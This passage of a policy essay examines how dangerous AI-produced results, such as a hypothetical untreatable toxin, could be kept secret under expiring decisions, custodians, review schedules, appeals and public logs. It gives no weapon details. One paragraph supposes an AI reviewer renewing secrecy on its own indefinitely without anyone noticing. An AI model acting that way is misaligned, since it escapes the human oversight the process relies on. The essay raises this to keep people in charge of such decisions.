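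There is also a practical argument for lasting secrecy, because governments can watch large data centers but not every laptop. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) warns that if dangerous AI abilities come to need little computing power, controlling hardware may stop working and controlling scientific information may become critical. He also criticizes how companies do this. The AI company Conjecture's 2022 policy on hazardous information left decisions to an appointed coordinator, and he found nothing in it that would hold that person accountable for a mistake.

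A company could delete a dangerous result instead of guarding it. Deletion would cost almost nothing, and thieves could not steal the result from the company. But defenders could never study it, and anyone with a similar model might produce it again. Deletion works best for results that were hard to find and would not help defenders.

Permanent secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. According to Lewis and colleagues, American worries about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own program. Even a public list that gave only the subjects of permanently secret AI results would help someone choose a weapon.

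### Treating AI research as born secret

The broadest proposal would make AI research secret by law from the moment it exists, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons information. Mark and Scher think classifying research is a sound policy for restricting dangerous AI, but expect it to face serious difficulty in court.

Congress would first have to pass a law, because no agency now has the authority to classify privately produced AI research. The law would then have to withstand a First Amendment challenge, because forbidding publication in advance is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the test was whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people.

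That test is hard to meet for a danger nobody has seen yet. The government could point to Hiroshima when it defended nuclear secrecy. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for stopping publication because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival. A judge might be easier to persuade about a specific method for making a biological weapon than about a paper on training AI models more efficiently.

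The law may also treat different parts of an AI system differently. In a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle, a court treated source code as speech, partly because researchers used it to communicate. By the same reasoning, the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, but probably not a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because people don't use weights to exchange ideas.

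Mark and Scher think the government could more easily require a license to release a model. Even a licensing system that restricts speech can be lawful if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and review by a judge, and if the government must justify each refusal. A secrecy law with the same safeguards would probably be easier to defend than one with no end date, though it would still be a ban on publishing.

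An AI agency could also be too slow. Federal approval to collect the same information from ten or more people or companies can take up to 208 days, and open models could catch up with the leading ones in that time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from such procedures, which would make it faster but remove some of the public's chances to object.

A born-secret rule would also cover far too much. Most AI research is useful and fairly harmless, so in the model's terms *b* is larger than *h* and there is no reason to withhold it. AI researchers don't need materials as scarce as those needed to build a bomb, so other people are more likely to rediscover what the government hides. It would make more sense to restrict narrow categories of dangerous results, with a stated reason for each.

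None of these constitutional limits stops a company from choosing to keep its own discoveries secret. The First Amendment restricts the government, so a company can keep them secret indefinitely without having to meet the test from the Pentagon Papers case.

### Letting the decision expire

A dangerous result may have to stay secret for a very long time, but the decision to withhold it doesn't have to last that long. The holder's permission to withhold can run out while the information is still secret, and somebody then has to decide again whether to keep withholding it.

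Suppose that in March 2027 a company's model describes a toxin that no known treatment can stop. If the secrecy itself expires in March 2030, the description becomes public that month, whether or not a treatment exists. If instead the decision to keep it secret expires in March 2028, the company has to justify the secrecy again by then, and the description stays secret in the meantime. The company might renew the decision 30 times, but each time it would have to show that there was still no treatment and that nobody else had published the result.

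The rule has to specify what happens if the company misses the date. Letting the secrecy lapse, as the Invention Secrecy Act does, puts useful pressure on the holder, but it would be reckless for a toxin with no treatment. A safer penalty would be to transfer control of the result to an outside custodian, which could keep it secret, share it with defenders or release it. The company would still have a reason to meet the date, but the public wouldn't bear the risk if it forgot.

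Events can bring the expiry date forward. For the toxin, the decision to withhold the description could expire after a year, when a treatment passes a named test, or when someone else publishes the description, whichever comes first. If a treatment passes the test, that would lead to a new decision instead of automatic publication, which leaves time to check whether the treatment works well enough and whether hospitals have it.

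The right interval between reviews depends on how fast the facts change. A year is probably too long for a software flaw, since open models may match today's best models within months. For a result that depends on rare laboratory skills, a yearly review may be enough, provided that a new technique or a major model release can trigger an earlier one.

Renewal could become a formality, as it seems to have become for invention secrecy orders. Requiring the holder to present new evidence each time would make that harder. For a software flaw, the evidence could include the results of many new attempts to find it with the latest open models. For a toxin, it could include the results of treatment tests since the last decision. A holder who had refused to let anyone run those tests, as happened with type H, would have no new results to present.

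## Running reviews and appeals over withheld AI answers

If a decision to withhold a dangerous result expires, somebody has to be ready to decide whether to keep withholding it. For the toxin that a company's model described in March 2027, that means keeping a file, telling the public something about the case, reviewing the decision on time and hearing appeals from anyone who thinks the secrecy should end.

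The company could do all this itself, or several companies could hand their results to an independent custodian. A shared custodian would notice if three companies separately filed the same toxin, which would be good evidence that others can rediscover it. But it would also keep many dangerous results in one place, which would attract thieves.

### The fullest published proposal

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out the most complete procedure published so far. It covers safety research, where a paper might claim that a model is safe but leave out prompts or data that could help someone misuse it.

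A committee decides on each restriction. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one outside expert, though a company's own safety team can sometimes replace the expert. The members complete and sign a five-part template:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale?
2. How likely is the harm, and how bad would it be?
3. Would cutting details or limiting access reduce it?
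4. How much will the committee release, and to whom?
5. On what date, or under what condition, will someone reconsider?

Any missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then shows the kind of material withheld, the level of disclosure, the review date and the names of the committee members who signed. Outsiders can challenge the restriction, the committee's independence, or secrecy that has continued past its review date. A fresh committee hears the challenge, and at least half its members must be new to the case.

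Nobody has shown that this works. Navaie tried out a scoring scheme on eight research papers but didn't test the withholding procedure, and describes the whole code as a proposal that still needs validation.

The review process for safety papers would have to change in several ways to handle dangerous AI answers. Readers of a safety paper can see that something is missing and ask for it, but a dangerous answer may have no paper, so an appeal must be able to start without anyone requesting it. The lead researcher has a vote in the process for papers, but a company's staff should explain a result to the committee without voting on it. Nobody who made the original decision should take part in the appeal.

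Naming the people who signed makes them answerable, but if the result concerns a weapon, criminals also learn whom to threaten. The log could list the custodian's members without linking them to particular results. The proposal also relies on someone complaining when a review date passes, and there may be nobody outside who knows enough to complain.

### An adapted procedure

With those changes, a custodian could handle the toxin like this:

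1. **Record.** By April 1, 2027, the company files the result and its answers to the five questions.
2. **Decide.** Within 30 days, three members from outside the company approve secrecy for one year or order release. The result stays secret until they vote.
3. **Log.** The custodian adds a coded entry to a public log.
4. **Review.** The members decide again by April 2028, or sooner if a treatment passes a named test or someone else publishes the toxin.
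5. **Appeal.** A separate panel hears challenges from outsiders and cases that the rules send to it automatically.
6. **Release.** The custodian publishes the result, publishes part of it, or shares it with people who can use it for defense.

### What to put in the file

A popular model might refuse the same question about the toxin a million times, so keeping a separate file for every refusal would be unworkable. Keeping one file for each dangerous result is more manageable. One file for all toxins would take even less work, but it would keep harmless answers secret along with the dangerous ones.

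The file should have a sealed part that describes the toxin and a second part that gives the reasons for secrecy and the evidence behind them. Some reviewers could then work from the second part alone. Writing two parts takes longer, and a carelessly written second part might reveal the secret, so a technical reader has to check it.

A company might also file nothing. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a public record for secret surveillance orders and acknowledged that technology alone can't make a log match what happened. Inspectors would need to randomly sample the subjects on which a company blocks answers and check them against its files.

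### What to show the public

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper about outside evaluators, sets out four ways to disclose a confidential review, from saying nothing to publishing a detailed report. Saying nothing avoids the risks of disclosure, but outsiders then can't judge the review or press the company to act on it. Whoever keeps a log of withheld results faces a similar choice about how much to disclose.

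| Public information | What outsiders can do with it | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Totals for all results | See whether secrecy is growing | Very little |
| Coded entry with dates and a hash | Notice a missed review, and check the file after release | When the company found something |
| Entry naming the subject | Appeal with relevant evidence | Where to look |

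Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page already names the product affected by each flaw the team reports. Willis (2025), announcing the policy for Project Zero, called such entries "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers" in response to the objection that they help attackers.

That is a fair answer for software, because people already assume that large operating systems have flaws. But a poisoner could learn from an entry reading "toxin, no known treatment" that a search could succeed, so the coded entry is better for results like this. The custodian could also post entries in quarterly batches, so that nobody can match one to the release of a new model.

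Readers can still infer something from a coded entry if the log has only three entries, all from one company. In that case the custodian should publish only totals until the log has more entries. Frankle and colleagues showed how courts could calculate joint statistics without showing one another their cases, and companies that refused to share a custodian could do the same.

### Proofs that reveal only that a result exists

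A company can prove that it has a result, rather than only logging it. A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that convinces others that a statement is true without showing them why. In March 2026 Google researchers used one to show that they had a quantum circuit, a sequence of operations for a future quantum computer, that would reduce the computing resources needed to break the cryptography protecting Bitcoin. The circuit was found by people rather than an AI system, but the problem of disclosure is the same.

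*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) proved that its team had a circuit of a stated size that correctly performed the most important step of a quantum attack on most inputs. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) argued that an unsupported claim could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, while publishing the full circuit could help attackers.

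The secret lasted about two months. Schrottenloher (2026) then published a similar design in full in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. It needed about 1.5 percent more quantum bits than Google's and 6.5 to 10 percent fewer of the most demanding operations. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reported on an open contest for people and AI agents. By July 26, multiplying those two numbers for the contest's best circuit gave less than half of Google's figure, though the comparison is only rough because the circuits perform different tasks.

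Craig Gidney, who found Google's improvement, now thinks the team should have published openly. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) gives three reasons. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and he says the team's paper led directly to the contest. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Violent people can also learn from the proof whom to force to reveal the solution.

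The announcement was only part of the cause, because Google had published the main idea four months earlier in a paper on another subject, and Schrottenloher connected the two. Nobody knows how long the circuit would have stayed secret without the announcement. The proof gave defenders a reason to replace their cryptography sooner, although the software for checking it had bugs, since fixed, that could have let false proofs pass.

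Proofs of existence therefore suit threats that defenders can act on without the details. They are a poor choice for the toxin, because poisoners would learn that it exists and hospitals still couldn't prepare for it without knowing what it is.

A proof used in private could still let an appeals panel check a claim without reading the secret. But *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that no general method can do this when the answer depends on an experiment or a person's judgment. For instance, the panel couldn't ask a laboratory whether a treatment works on the toxin without telling it what the toxin is.

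They also found a way around the problem. If the laboratory digitally signs its result, the company can prove that it has a genuine signed result without showing the panel the toxin. Fewer people then know the secret, but the laboratory still has to see the toxin, and everyone has to trust it to report honestly.

### How often to review

Yearly reviews catch changes quickly, but they can overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose a custodian receives 500 new results a year and never releases any. The table compares yearly reviews with reviews at doubling intervals, which fall when a result is 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 years old.

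| Year | Reviews with yearly renewal | Reviews with doubling intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 3,500 | 1,500 |
| 15 | 7,500 | 2,000 |
| 31 | 15,500 | 2,500 |

In year 31, yearly renewal covers 31 groups of 500 results, while the doubling schedule covers five. If one reviewer can handle 100 results a year, the custodian needs 155 reviewers for yearly renewal and 25 for the doubling schedule.

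Releasing results also limits the review load. If each yearly review ended the secrecy of one result in ten, the load would level off at 5,000 reviews a year. The FBI fell behind on reviewing its gag orders. EFF calculated that it was issuing more than 850 national security letters a month but reviewing only about 594 gags.

The main weakness of doubling is the 16-year gap after the fourth review, which is far too long when AI is changing quickly. Capping the gap at eight years would add a review at age 23 and raise the load in year 31 to only 3,000. Software flaws would still need much faster reviews.

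Events such as a treatment or a publication should still trigger an early review. But if every powerful new open model triggered a review of every result, the custodian would again have to review all 15,500 at once. The custodian could instead test automatically whether the new model can produce each result, and review only those the model can produce. These tests have to run on the custodian's own computers, because sending the questions to another company would disclose them.

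### Who reads the secret

Every reviewer could leak the result. With three new reviewers each time, 93 people would see the toxin over 31 years under yearly renewal, compared with 18 under the capped schedule. Reusing reviewers would reduce the number further, but people tend to defend their own earlier decisions. A reasonable compromise is to keep one technical reader and replace the other two, who would normally see only the reasons and evidence.

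Some fields already review secrets in confidence. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) cites classified peer review, medical ethics boards that read patients' data, and emergency teams that examine software attacks before the public hears of them. These groups can't prevent every leak, but the alternative is to let the company judge its own secrets.

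AI systems could do some of the reading by working through thousands of files on an isolated computer, and the custodian could delete their copies afterwards. But a model from the company that filed the result may miss the same things as the model that produced it, and nobody can hold it responsible for a mistake. Any model able to judge a weapon might also improve it, so its notes would need as much protection as the original file.

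The State Department's cable program may have missed between 4 and 17 percent of sensitive cables, on the rough estimate given earlier. That miss rate might be tolerable for old diplomatic messages but not for information about toxins. It would also be a mistake to let a model renew secrecy on its own, since it could renew everything forever without anyone noticing. AI reviewers would be better used to search for new treatments, test for rediscovery and flag files that people should read early, while people make the decisions.

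### Appeals when nobody knows there is a secret

American courts have had a similar problem with secret orders for electronic surveillance. *Gagged, Sealed & Delivered* (Smith 2012), a magistrate judge's account, explains that almost nobody appeals these orders. According to Frankle and colleagues' summary of the reasons, the person under surveillance doesn't know about the order, and the phone or internet company saves money by cooperating. An agency that loses may avoid appealing because an appeal could set a precedent that restricts it later.

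Judges therefore get no guidance from higher courts on how to apply the law. A custodian of AI results could lack guidance in the same way, because the company that files a result wants it kept secret and the people who would benefit from it don't know it exists.

One remedy is to appoint an advocate who is cleared to read the file and whose job is to argue for release. The advocate can point out that a treatment is nearly ready or that the company has exaggerated the danger. But this means one more person sees the file, and an advocate who works with the same panel for years may stop arguing very hard. The custodian could choose advocates from a small pool, rotate them and publish how often they win.

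Automatic referral sends some cases to the appeals panel even if nobody appeals. Good candidates are split votes, every third renewal and a random sample of the rest. If the panel rechecked a random 250 of 2,500 renewals and found that 5 percent were wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between about 2 and 8 percent. ISCAP's reversal rate can't provide such an estimate, because requesters choose which refusals to appeal.

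The rules have to require these referrals, since courts might not. In *Merrick Garland v. Under Seal* (2022), the Ninth Circuit rejected a company's argument that a judge who upholds an FBI gag must schedule a later review.

Some outsiders will still have a reason to appeal. If a model refuses to answer a toxicologist's question, she knows an answer might exist. She could send the refusal to the custodian, perhaps with evidence about a new treatment. As with a Glomar response, the custodian would have to give her the same reply whether or not it held a matching result. It could still review any result it had, but she would learn the outcome only if it released something.

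The result should stay secret during an appeal, because nobody can undo its release. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for audits of AI research teams, similarly keeps any limits in force until its review board rules. Because a slow appeal keeps the result secret for longer, the panel needs a deadline of its own, perhaps 90 days. Without one, it could end up with a backlog like ISCAP's.

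Under the same proposal, the board relies mainly on the original audit meeting, so that the team can't prepare better answers afterwards. A panel reviewing a withheld result should use the original file to decide whether secrecy was justified at the start, but it needs new evidence to decide whether secrecy is still justified.

### Releasing part of a result

Navaie lists four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with dangerous details removed, access for vetted people, and delayed release. An AI company can also let its model answer the question for approved users while refusing everyone else.

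For the toxin, the custodian could first give the description to a few laboratories working on a treatment. Once a treatment worked, the custodian could publish instructions for doctors without explaining how to make the toxin. This gives the public most of the benefit early, but each release may help someone guess what is still withheld. Before each release, the custodian should check the new material against everything already released about the same result and what other people have published.

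When the secrecy ends completely, the custodian should also publish its reasons and votes. Outsiders could check the file against the hash in the log and judge whether the danger was ever real. Companies may object that this exposes honest mistakes, but nobody could learn from those mistakes if they stayed secret.

### When nobody does the review

Secrecy with no end date easily becomes permanent. In Houston, judges sealed 3,886 surveillance orders between 1995 and 2007 "until further order of the court", and 99.8 percent were still sealed in 2008, according to RCFP, a press freedom group. The Southern District of Texas' *In re Sealing and Non-Disclosure of Pen/Trap* counted 4,234 orders, of which 3,877 remained completely sealed. Based on the two counts, nearly all of the 350 or so orders not sealed this way appear to have been open, though some may never have been sealed at all.

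A review date helps only if there is a default outcome when people miss it. Automatic release could be catastrophic for the toxin, while automatic renewal would extend the secrecy every time a review was missed. The right default depends on how much harm release could do, so the custodian should choose the default when first approving the secrecy.

For most results, such as a software flaw that has a patch, a missed review should lead to publication after 30 days' public notice, which gives the company a last chance to ask for a review. If release could kill many people, the result should stay secret but pass out of the company's control, and the custodian should have to complete the review within 60 days.

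If the custodian missed that date too, the case should go straight to the appeals panel, where an advocate would argue for release. The log would show the entry as overdue, and the custodian's head would have to explain the delay in public. If the panel also failed to act, the result would stay secret through neglect. That is still better than publishing a weapon design because an office was short of staff, and outsiders could at least see the neglect.

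Companies would have a reason to call every result catastrophic. The custodian should therefore treat each result as ordinary unless its members vote to classify it as catastrophic, and they should repeat that vote at each review. The custodian could also charge companies a yearly fee for each secret, which would pay for reviewers and encourage companies to release results they no longer needed to hide. A high fee might tempt companies not to file, so it would work only alongside inspections.

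### Signs of failure

A custodian can seem busy while its reviews change nothing. It should publish figures that would reveal this, including:

- **Late reviews:** the share that miss their date, and by how long.
- **Growth:** new secrets compared with reviews completed and secrets ended.
- **Renewals:** the share of reviews that end in more secrecy, and the share of those renewals that cite no new evidence.
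- **Errors:** how often the appeals panel overturns randomly chosen renewals.
- **Danger ratings:** the share of results in the catastrophic class.
- **Stale secrets:** how long results stay withheld after someone else has published them.
- **Missing files:** how many results inspectors find that companies never filed.
- **Leaks:** how many results escape through reviewers, advocates or laboratories.

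A renewal rate of 99 percent may be reasonable for toxins with no treatment, so no single figure proves failure. The same rate would be much more worrying if most renewals repeated the previous year's reasons word for word and the panel overturned a fifth of its random sample. The custodian should set warning levels before it starts work, because once it has results, it will be tempted to explain them away. An outside auditor should check the figures, since the custodian could make its record look better by closing difficult cases without a decision or moving their review dates.
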